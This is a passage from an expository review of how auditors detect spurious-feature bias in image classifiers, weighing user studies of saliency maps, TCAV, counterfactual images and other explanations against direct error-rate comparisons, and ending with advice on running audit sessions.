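TCAV separated the balanced network from the others, but gave a higher score to the network with a gap of 3.7 points than to the one with a gap of 25.9. The gender gap in errors among biased maps tracked the true gap best. But the auditor has to know the gender of the person in each image to calculate it, and the explanations were supposed to replace that labelling.

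The mismatch arises partly because a map shows whether a network uses the face, while an accuracy gap shows whether its error rate differs between men and women. A network can use faces a little without making more errors on one group than the other. The smaller gaps are also uncertain. With at most 200 images per group, a difference between 2.0 and 3.7 points could easily be chance.

Explanations did not clearly save effort either. Tong and Kagal estimate that judging a map takes about as much work as labelling an image. TCAV needed 100 example images per concept, and portraits from an existing collection did not work well because they were cropped differently. Most of the people in the new examples were white, so the gender concepts also partly measured race.

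Maps should have an advantage when there are many suspect attributes, because one map can highlight any of them. Two classes and two yes-or-no attributes make 8 groups to fill with images, but ten attributes make 2,048. Tong and Kagal tried maps on a network that associated basketball with both men and red jerseys. Most of the maps highlighted the clothing, which had the stronger effect, so it was hard to estimate the effect of gender.

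The study used one old architecture and only two explanation methods, but later work has not removed the basic difficulty. Labelled groups also have problems. Labelling by hand is often infeasible, as Delzer and Bender found, and the rarest groups can be too small for reliable comparisons. If a classifier gets 8 out of 10 images in a rare group right, its true accuracy on that group could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

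### Choosing a procedure

If the auditor knows the attribute, can label it, and has enough images in every group, she should compare error rates across groups. This measures the harm directly on real images and doesn't require the model's weights. It is also the best option for attributes such as sex, which affect the whole image and are difficult to edit cleanly.

Editing images is better than comparing existing ones if the feature is easy to add or remove and few images break the usual pairing of feature and class. An auditor with only ten tagged X-rays of healthy patients can paste the tag onto 200 others. Editing is also better at identifying the cause. In patients with a chest drain, for example, the lung may already have partly re-expanded, so a difference in error rates between them and untreated patients could come from the lung. Adding only a drain to an image isolates the drain's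 effect.

Explanations are worth the effort mainly when the auditor does not yet know what to label or edit. Maps are enough to suggest a visible object, and counterfactual images can suggest a colour or texture. Once she suspects a feature, she can test it by changing the image, then label a sample of real images to find out how common the feature is. If a tag with a spurious score of 0.89 appears on 5% of healthy patients' X-rays, it could cause false diagnoses in about 0.05 × 0.89 ≈ 4.5% of healthy patients.

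## Whether people find a classifier's bias with explanations

Explanations are most useful to an auditor who does not yet know which feature to suspect, but they help only if she notices that feature in them. Researchers test whether people notice it by showing them a classifier with a known bias, meaning that it relies on a feature it should not use. Some studies ask people to name the feature, while others ask them to predict the classifier's answers or say whether they would recommend it. Results range from almost everyone finding the bias to people doing worse than if they had guessed.

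### Huskies, wolves and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. A pretrained convolutional network turned each photograph into features, and a linear model trained on those features made the prediction. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

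The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier was right about eight of them and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions.

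The number of people who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25, according to three independent readers of the answers.

That rise is too large to be chance, but the explanations may not have caused all of it. Ribeiro and colleagues had no separate group that answered twice without explanations. The students saw the same photographs again, both of the classifier's mistakes suggested that it relied on snow, and being asked again may have made the students look for something they had missed. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) cites the experiment as an example of a study without a baseline comparison.

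### The same task with separate groups

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the husky and wolf task and added two others. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of about 240 for each task, leaving out those who failed a practice session, a quiz or an attention check. Each person saw only one kind of map, or none.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then guessed what it would predict for seven new ones. They did not have to name the bias. The maps accompanied only the study photographs, because a map of a test photograph might have revealed the answer. In the husky and wolf task, the classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, so anyone who always guessed the correct animal would have scored about 50%.

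One group saw a sham map, which marks whatever stands out to the eye and does not depend on the classifier. If people had done better with the sham map, it could only have been because an extra picture made them pay more attention.

The second task used a classifier that tells two plant families apart by their leaves, a distinction untrained people find very hard to make. The third used a ResNet-50 that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, averaged over the three rounds.

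| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Sham | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map. This is much stronger evidence that maps can reveal a background bias than the 2016 experiment, because it comes from separate groups. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves, but no map helped with the foxes.

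The plain gradient was among the least useful maps for huskies and wolves but among the most useful for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that it breaks up a large area, such as snow, into scattered specks that people find hard to interpret. The leaf classifier seemed to rely on veins and leaf edges, fine details that the gradient shows well.

They suggest that the maps fail for the foxes because a map shows where the classifier gets its evidence but not what it responds to there, such as an ear's pointed tip or broad base. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more similar. However, most of this pattern comes from differences between only three tasks, and the fox classifier may also have made mistakes that followed no simple rule.

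The study also compared the maps' usefulness with their scores on a deletion test. The maps with the best deletion scores were not the most useful, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. The map with the best technical score may therefore not be the easiest for an auditor to learn from.

### Naming a planted bias

Predicting a classifier's answers well suggests that a person has learned its rule, but an auditor must also be able to state it. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024), in *Reasoning with trees*, tested this with three networks they had trained to tell cats from dogs. In the training photographs, all the cats were on cushions for the first network, all the dogs appeared with a grid for the second, and all the cats appeared with people for the third.

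The 34 volunteers came from several continents and professions, and more than half were not experts in AI. For each network and each of ten kinds of map, they saw explanations of the same five photographs and said what they thought the highlighted regions were. The table gives the percentage of volunteers who named the planted feature for six of the ten kinds of map.

| Map | Cats on cushions | Dogs with grids | Cats with people |
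|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 11.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.8 | 2.9 | 20.6 |
| Occlusion | 5.9 | 0 | 32.4 |
| LIME | 5.9 | 5.9 | 35.3 |
| ACE | 0 | 44.1 | 5.9 |
| Tree-CaOC | 18.8 | 46.9 | 36.4 |

ACE looks for image segments that recur across a class. Tree-CaOC, the researchers' own method, divides an image into nested regions, covers each one and records how far the image drops in a ranking of images by class score. It did best overall, but in each case fewer than half of the volunteers named the feature. Its figures were 47%, 59% and 58% including volunteers who said only that the map highlighted the background.

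Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues present these results as evidence for their method, which did beat the standard maps on all three networks. But the differences are uncertain, because 46.9% of about 32 people is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 64%. The study also had no group that saw the photographs without maps, and some people might have thought of cushions anyway after seeing five cats on five cushions.

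Grad-CAM was the best map for huskies and wolves in the earlier study and almost the worst here. With Grad-CAM, 97% to 100% of the volunteers thought that the first two networks were focusing on the animal, and they may have been right. A network can learn to classify a photograph of a cat on a cushion correctly from either the cat or the cushion. The husky and wolf classifier of 2016, by contrast, followed the snow even when that led it to the wrong animal. A low score here could therefore mean that the volunteers misread the map, that the map missed the bias, or that the network relied less on the planted feature than its makers intended.

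### Would you sell this classifier?

An auditor may notice something odd in an explanation map without changing their decision about the classifier. In their 2020 paper on debugging, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to play the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of the participants reported some experience with machine learning.

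Participants saw photographs of dogs, the breeds a ResNet-50 had predicted, and maps from one of three explanation methods. They rated whether the classifier was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The biased classifier was trained on images in which each of ten breeds had its own background. Beagles, for example, were always in a canyon, and Great Pyrenees were always in snow.

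| Map | Sound classifier, median | Biased classifier, median | Sound classifier, mean | Biased classifier, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants clearly preferred the sound classifier when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad explanations. With integrated gradients, they could not tell the two classifiers apart and rated the biased one slightly higher on average.

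Adebayo and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that people judge a classifier mainly by its predictions. Ratings of the biased classifier varied widely, and some participants still recommended it. Participants rejected a classifier trained on random labels much more firmly, giving it median ratings of 1 and 2. Those who rejected this classifier, or one whose last layer had random weights, mostly cited its wrong predictions rather than the maps.

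That holds for faults that produce obviously wrong breeds, but not for the biased classifier. For each kind of map, most participants explained their rating of this classifier by saying that the map had not highlighted the part they expected. The maps seem to have influenced them, though not enough to make them firmly reject the classifier.

It is less clear how much the maps added, because every participant saw them. A set of images in which every beagle stands in a canyon might look suspicious even without the maps. The paper also notes that people can check a dog's breed for themselves, and that they might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about.

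### Warned and unwarned participants

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added a control group that saw only predictions. The study's 200 participants included 51 machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field. The researchers told one group that the classifier might rely on spurious features and gave the other no warning. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. Those given explanations saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

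| Explanation | Sound, unwarned | Sound, warned | Biased, unwarned | Biased, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that unwarned participants did not reject the biased classifier with any of the explanations. Among warned participants, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Not counting a 3 as rejection is reasonable if the rating is the final decision, since a 3 would not keep a classifier off the market.

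The same table supports a more favourable reading. Unwarned participants who saw only predictions gave the biased classifier a median rating of 4, the same as the sound one. With each type of explanation the median was 3, a statistically significant difference from the control group. If a 3 leads an auditor to investigate further, the explanations were useful.

The ratings of the sound classifier help to decide between these readings. Among participants who had not been warned, influential training images lowered its median rating to 3 as well, so the images seem to have made people more sceptical without helping them tell the classifiers apart. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the sound classifier's median stayed at 4 and the biased one's was 3, so those participants did detect a small difference.

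The warning did not widen the gap between the median ratings of the two classifiers. With SmoothGrad, the unbiased classifier still got a 4 and the biased one a 3. With TCAV, they got a 3 and a 2, so the warned TCAV group seems to have rejected the biased classifier partly because it rated both classifiers lower. Warned participants without explanations preferred the biased classifier, by 4 to 3. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, so a one-point gap may reflect a larger or smaller shift in opinion.

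### Synthetic animals with known biases

Whether people recommend a classifier depends on both whether they think it is biased and whether they think the bias matters. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports pilot studies in which people considered a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some participants in the dog-breed studies may likewise have noticed that the classifier relied on the background and not minded.

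Sixt and colleagues therefore asked people directly which features a classifier used. They also avoided photographs of real animals, which people already have opinions about. Pasting real animals onto new backgrounds would not have helped, because the results look artificial and make people suspect the background.

Their images show two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each with a spine made of four blocks and legs made of four more. One pair of legs is shifted towards the middle of the body in Peeky and away from it in Stretchy. The researchers can separately change the animal's colour, the shape of its blocks, its posture and the colour of the background.

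They planted two biases. Stretchies tended to have rounder blocks than Peekies, and when the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Posture and background had nothing to do with the label. To check what the trained network had learned, the researchers changed one feature at a time:

| Feature | Predictions that changed | Share of the change in the logit that a linear rule explains |
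|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 93.3% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 75.1% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.6% |

Changing the background altered almost as many predictions as changing the shape, but in no consistent direction. The study therefore counted the background as irrelevant.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees through an online platform and excluded 48 whose written answers suggested they had copied text or badly misunderstood the task. Participants watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They then judged whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier.

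The baseline group got no explanation beyond the predictions. It saw 50 images in five columns, ordered from those the network classified as Peekies with very high certainty to those it classified as Stretchies with very high certainty. A second group saw counterfactual images. A third saw concepts that software had found in one of the network's inner layers, each with five example images and a highlighted region.

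The counterfactual images did not need a separate generator. The classifier was an invertible network, which turns an image x into features φ(x) and can turn features back into an image. Its logit is w·φ(x) + b, so the researchers could move the features along the weights w and convert the result back:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αw)

This changes the logit by exactly α‖w‖². Each row of the display showed one animal changing gradually as α increased. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

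| Explanation | Overall | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted predictions only | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5 | 100 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

Counterfactual images and sorted predictions did not differ significantly overall. Counterfactual images were significantly better for legs and colour and significantly worse for the background, although the researchers had not planned these separate comparisons.

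### Why people missed colour and suspected the background

Colour mattered mainly when the legs did not clearly identify the animal. When they did, both animals came in all colours, so participants who looked at the sorted images saw plenty of blue Stretchies and red Peekies. Many expected a relevant feature to fit every image, so they dismissed colour after seeing a few exceptions. Those who thought in terms of probabilities, noting that Peekies were more often blue, coped better with the exceptions.

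Two earlier tests had similar results. In 2021, Schuessler and colleagues gave 30 people sorted predictions from a classifier with a colour bias and a rotation bias. Only 43% found the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias, while 83% recognised that the classifier used the position of the limbs. In a preliminary study for the 2022 experiment, 49% of 43 people judged colour correctly.

All-or-nothing reasoning could easily mislead an auditor too. For example, she might rule out the copyright tag in the PASCAL VOC horse photographs because it appeared on only some of them.

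Counterfactual images helped because they showed one animal at a time changing colour as the classifier's score for it changed, so participants did not have to compare many animals or work out how often each colour occurred.

The same display made the background look important to some participants. The researchers trained another network to measure the changes in the counterfactual images, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. On average, leg position changed by 0.662, shape by 0.624, colour by 0.440 and the background by only 0.045. In their written answers, 29 of the 62 participants said they saw no change in the background, and 21 said they did. Of those 21, 12 concluded that the background was relevant, and 9 that the change was too small to matter.

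The 12 people's errors were understandable, because they knew that the images were supposed to show what the classifier responds to, and the background did change. Displaying the size of each change could have prevented most of these errors, as could a direct test that altered only the background.

Participants who saw concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The animal's colour, shape and leg position all occupy the same part of the image, so highlighting the animal could indicate any of them. Many participants expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and every time, for instance by marking only the legs. The highlighted regions usually covered at least the whole animal, so these participants could conclude that the legs did not matter. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the logit (0.21 to 0.34).

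These concepts differ from those in TCAV, which the auditor names and illustrates with example images. The poor result therefore doesn't contradict TCAV's better result in the dog-breed study.

### Choosing between two possibilities

Even when people know the possible answers, they can misread a saliency map. In their 2018 paper on TCAV, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written on it. In one training set, the caption always matched the picture. In others, random words replaced some or all of the captions. The researchers then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to see how much it relied on the picture itself.

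In one experiment, 50 online workers each saw four pictures at a time with saliency maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture. But workers who saw maps from the network trained with matching captions thought the caption was more important. A likely reason is that letters, like the hospital tags in the 2022 experiments, stand out in these maps whether or not a network uses them. Whenever one of the two methods led workers to the right answer, the other led them to the wrong one.

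The experiment is good evidence against relying on these maps alone, but weaker evidence that people would do better with TCAV. Kim and colleagues found that TCAV scores closely matched the networks' true behaviour, but they did not test whether workers could understand the scores.

A more recent study found similar problems with faces. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, trained one fair and two biased convolutional networks to recognise faces. They trained the fair network on a balanced set of synthetic faces. The dark-skinned faces always looked straight ahead in one biased network's training data, and the light-skinned faces did in the other's.

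Forty people each made 32 comparisons between LRP maps from different networks. They chose the fair network over the one with the dark-skinned bias 52.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from guessing. They chose the network with the light-skinned bias over the fair one 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). Their confidence did not reliably indicate which network was fair.

The 58.1% is probably a little less certain than the p-value implies, because the test treats all choices as independent even though each person made many of them. But even exactly 50% would have been a poor result for the maps.

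This kind of bias is also particularly hard to see in an explanation. It comes from a combination missing from the training data, such as dark-skinned faces in profile, and no region of a photograph corresponds to that gap. A biased network may use the eyes and nose just as a fair one does but recognise some people less accurately. Comparing error rates by skin tone and pose would measure the problem directly.

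### Comparing the designs

Maps worked best when the classifier consistently relied on a large, visible part of the image, such as the snow behind the wolves. They failed when the important detail was a property of a region, such as the shape of a fox's ear, or a gap in the training data. The counterfactual images made colour easier to find, even though it was in the same place as shape and leg position. An auditor who suspects a bias involving such a property has more reason to try counterfactual images than another kind of map.

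How much explanations add depends heavily on the comparison group. Colin and colleagues found a gain of 21 percentage points for Grad-CAM, but their participants without maps saw only 15 photographs in total, five at a time. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, the baseline group saw 50 images at once, sorted by score, and explanations did not significantly improve on that. Auditors can always sort images by score themselves, so this stricter comparison is more relevant to them, and they should probably look at the sorted images before computing any maps.

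In the 2022 dog-breed study, a warning made people in some groups more critical of a sound classifier without helping them tell it from a biased one. Workers in the caption experiment were told exactly what the two possibilities were and still did little better than chance. But people without such hints may not think of the right feature at all. In the cat and dog study, at most 47% of the volunteers named the planted feature.

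The effect of expertise is harder to assess, because none of these studies compared experts with lay people on the same task. The students who did well in 2016 had studied machine learning, but the online workers in the later husky and wolf study also benefited from maps. Lay people can see that snow is not part of a wolf, but recognising a chest drain as a shortcut takes medical knowledge, and none of the studies tested doctors on medical images.

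The participants also had much less time and freedom than an auditor. Those in the husky and wolf study spent five to eight minutes on the whole task. None of the experiments let people test a suspicion by editing an image, which would have corrected many of their mistakes. For example, if the 12 people who suspected the background of the synthetic animals had changed nothing but the background's colour in a hundred images, they would have seen about three predictions change, in no consistent direction.

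## Whether explanations help people predict a classifier and catch its errors

An auditor who knows which features a classifier relies on still has to judge how it will behave on images that nobody has collected yet. She may also have to choose between two models, and to decide whether a model's users could notice its wrong outputs. Knowing the features is not enough for these tasks. For example, someone may know that a network responds to snow but be unable to predict its output for a wolf in a half-snowy field, because that depends on how much weight the network gives snow relative to everything else in the picture. Colin and colleagues' participants learned to predict a classifier that sorted images by whether they contained snow, but few classifiers have one rule that explains most of their outputs.

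### Predicting the output for a new image

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether saliency maps help people predict the output of a network without a planted bias. They trained a VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC and asked 64 people with a technical background whether it would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar training images and the network's results for them. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these images, missed it in three, and reported an animal that was not there in three. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the 12 training images, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about.

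Participants with maps correctly predicted the network's output 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without maps (p = 0.045). The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71.4%, higher than either group.

The participants overestimated the network's accuracy, expecting it to be right on 67.3% of the photographs when it was right on only 42.9%. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. Maps help little in predicting misses, because when the network misses a cat, the map highlights almost nothing.

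The maps also changed what people looked for. With maps, 83.9% of the features participants named were parts of the animal or objects attached to it, such as legs or a saddle, compared with 54.6% without maps. Participants without maps more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties like contrast and lighting, which have no particular location.

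In 2025, Kares and colleagues gave participants a task closer to an auditor's. They saw three images of a class with their saliency maps and estimated what percentage of the class a ResNet-50 classified correctly. With Grad-CAM, their estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME. They also judged which of six further images the network would classify correctly, and got 37% wrong even with Grad-CAM. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped. Participants reported similar trust whichever kind of map they had seen, so an auditor's trust is a poor guide to which maps are most informative.

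### Spotting a wrong label

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a study in which 320 lay participants judged whether a ResNet-34's label for an image was right. Everyone saw the image, the label and the network's confidence. Some groups also saw a map made by Grad-CAM or by extremal perturbation, which searches for the small regions that best preserve the class score. Another group saw a sham map that marked whatever object stood out, and another saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the image in the network's internal features. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

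| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Sham map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the training images helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM or the sham map did, while the real maps did not differ significantly from the sham. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and three photographs of lorikeets made the mistake obvious because lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. A Grad-CAM map tends to highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong.

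With dog breeds, people were significantly worse at judging the classifier's labels when they were shown the three nearest training images or extremal perturbation than when they were shown no explanation. The dogs in the training images often looked almost identical to the dog being classified, so they seemed to confirm a wrong label.

These averages come from an artificial mixture in which two-thirds of the labels were wrong, with half of those errors caused by adversarial noise. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for ordinary photographs in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, a rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and maps raised this to as much as 88.8%. On dogs, a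 similar rule scored 81.1%. People who saw the nearest training images did slightly better, at 82.9%, and every other group did worse than the rule. The harm from showing similar dogs therefore came mainly from the unusual mixture, but an auditor who searches for failures may well assemble a mixture like it.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether maps with better automatic scores helped people more, by correlating participants' accuracy with three measures of how well a map matches a box around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. These scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, and the comparison included only correctly labelled images. Kares and colleagues tried a wider range of measures. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps that concentrated on the object were associated with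 better accuracy estimates, but for several other measures, better scores were associated with worse estimates. For instance, people made worse estimates with Grad-CAM and LIME maps that were more stable under small changes to the image, a property researchers usually consider desirable. These relationships are uncertain because the study used only 12 classes of images, but they are consistent with Colin and colleagues' result for deletion scores.

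Explanations can also make a wrong label look right. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of user studies, cites a 2018 experiment. The researchers added adversarial noise to ImageNet photographs, which cut a ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.3% to 8.0%, and asked online workers whether the resulting labels were relevant. At least four of five workers accepted 22.0% of the labels when shown the whole photograph, and 30.8% when shown only the eight segments that LIME ranked highest. Some of these labels were reasonable, because a photograph can contain several objects. But hiding the rest of the photograph also hides evidence against the label, so an auditor should keep the full image next to the explanation.

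In a November 2026 study, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether software could use maps to detect a network's false findings, without people reading the maps. For every finding that a network reported on a chest X-ray, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. They then used AUC to compare how well this measure and a simple measure of confidence, the distance between the network's logit and its decision threshold, separated correct findings from false ones. The table gives the results for the convolutional network.

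| Hospital | Concentration of the map on the chest | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At all three hospitals, the classifier's confidence was a better warning of errors than the maps were. Chapagai and colleagues also fitted an error detector on NIH data. Adding the maps raised its AUC by no more than 0.011 at any hospital and made the detector worse in Hanoi. Among NIH findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, whereas in Hanoi those with concentrated maps were more often right.

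The results were poor partly because this network's Grad-CAM map only shows the regional scores that make up the logit, so it can't provide independent evidence about whether the logit is right. A radiologist might notice details that a single measure of concentration doesn't capture, but the study did not test human readers.

### Choosing between two models

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked 43 people with some machine-learning experience to choose between two networks for detecting trains and buses. They had trained one network on correct labels. For the other, they had labelled photographs of cars, vans and trucks as trains or buses, so it mostly detected the wrong vehicles.

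Participants studied 32 photographs with both networks' predictions, then answered 15 questions about which network to use, most of them about individual photographs. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring about a third of a photograph would change a network's output. Some groups saw maps only while studying, and others also saw them during the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

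| Explanation | Shown during | Choosing a model | Effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad | Study only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| SmoothGrad | Study and test | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM | Study only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Grad-CAM | Study and test | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Ideal map | Study only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| Ideal map | Study and test | 75.6 | 68.1 |

None of the differences from the group without explanations was significant. Because Im and colleagues made six comparisons per task, they required a p-value below 0.05/6 ≈ 0.0083. The p-value was 0.010 for the drop to 48.9%, just above that threshold, and 0.074 for the rise to 80.0%.

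The groups were very small, and the 80.0% comes from just five people, who got 60 of 75 answers right. The paper's margins of error, about 10 percentage points either way, seem to be calculated as if every answer were independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The experiment therefore can't rule out that SmoothGrad helps considerably during study or does harm during the test.

Im and colleagues drew the ideal maps using hand-written rules instead of computing them from the networks. If a network predicted a train or bus, its map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if the image had none. If it predicted neither, its map highlighted some other object. When the networks agreed, the more confident one had the brighter map. The difference between the two maps always showed which choice was right, yet participants who saw them during the test were right only 75.6% of the time.

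Participants interpreted the maps in very different ways. One thought a network looked for "long horizontal smears". The ideal map made people more likely to mention the mistakes with cars (41.7%, compared with 16.7% without explanations), but it did not significantly improve their choices. In the blurring task, 83.3% of participants without explanations noticed that blurring did not change the output when the network had detected no train or bus. Only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM mentioned this. The maps may have distracted them from a simple pattern in the predictions.

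### What 68 user studies have in common

Müller's 2025 review covers 68 studies of how attribution maps affect people's performance. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because many studies had different results in different conditions.

The task explains much of this variation. Müller found benefits more often when people had to assess the AI, such as by finding its bias or predicting its output, than when they used the AI's help to assess an image, such as by identifying a bird or a disease. The evidence was most consistent for detecting biases. Maps did not help when a network confused two similar classes, as with the foxes in Colin and colleagues' study.

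In tasks about the AI, maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, perhaps because they show people that a network can fail on an image that people find easy. In tasks about the image, maps helped only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they could lead people to make more mistakes. In one of the studies, maps led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images.

The choice of attribution method mattered little, and in several studies even distorting the maps hardly affected performance. Müller's explanation is that a better map can't help with a task that depends on more than location. There are exceptions, such as the husky and wolf task.

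Müller's review included studies regardless of quality, and only 52.9% of them reported statistical tests. Fewer than one in ten tested experts in the subject of the images. The two kinds of task can also be hard to tell apart. Müller counts Nguyen and colleagues' experiment as a task about the image because participants had to know what the image showed, even though they were judging the network's label.

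An auditor usually has labelled test images, so she knows which outputs are wrong and can use maps to investigate why. A doctor who uses the classifier doesn't know the right answer and has to judge the image. Evidence that maps help auditors therefore doesn't show that they help doctors catch errors. If a developer relies on doctors to catch errors, the auditor should ask for an experiment in which doctors see both right and wrong outputs, with and without maps.

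### Running an audit session

No study has tested a complete procedure for audit sessions, but the experiments offer guidance on most of the choices.

In pilot tests, Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed that people looked at only some of the examples when shown too many, and got confused when they constantly switched between classes. They showed 12 examples at a time and kept sessions under 40 minutes to avoid fatigue. An auditor can likewise study about a dozen images of one class, including correct and wrong outputs, before moving to another class.

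The auditor should then test herself on new images. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has a useful format, although its experiment used graphs instead of photographs. Participants made 20 predictions and learned the right answer after each, then made 20 more without feedback. If the classifier gives each of two outputs equally often, an auditor who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right, and about a 4% chance of getting at least 26 out of 40. She should score the classifier's correct and wrong outputs separately, because she could have a good overall score and still be unable to predict errors.

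The auditor should write down her own label for each image and her guess at the classifier's output before she sees that output. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which was not specifically about image classifiers, people adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Writing down her answer at least lets the auditor see when the output has changed her mind. She can then look at the output and its confidence, and only after that at the map, because seeing it earlier might give away the answer.

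Before opening the maps, the auditor should list the features she suspects the classifier uses, including general ones such as contrast and lighting. She can add to the list as she goes, and should note which images support or contradict each suspicion. Müller cites interviews in which AI developers found one apparent problem in a few examples and stopped looking for others. Reviewing the full planned set of images guards against stopping early.

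Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues tested whether the order of a model's mistakes affects people's judgments in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026). Their 713 participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked the face a classifier had found, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In one experiment, everyone judged the same 40 images, but the wrong boxes came mostly early for some participants, mostly late for others, and evenly spread for the rest.

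The effect was small. On difficult images with wrong boxes, participants' final boxes overlapped with the model's by 19% in the group that saw most of the mistakes early, and by 24% in the other two groups. Reported trust did not differ between the groups. In a second experiment, people heard between sessions that the model had been updated, and its accuracy in one session had no effect on how much they agreed with it in the next.

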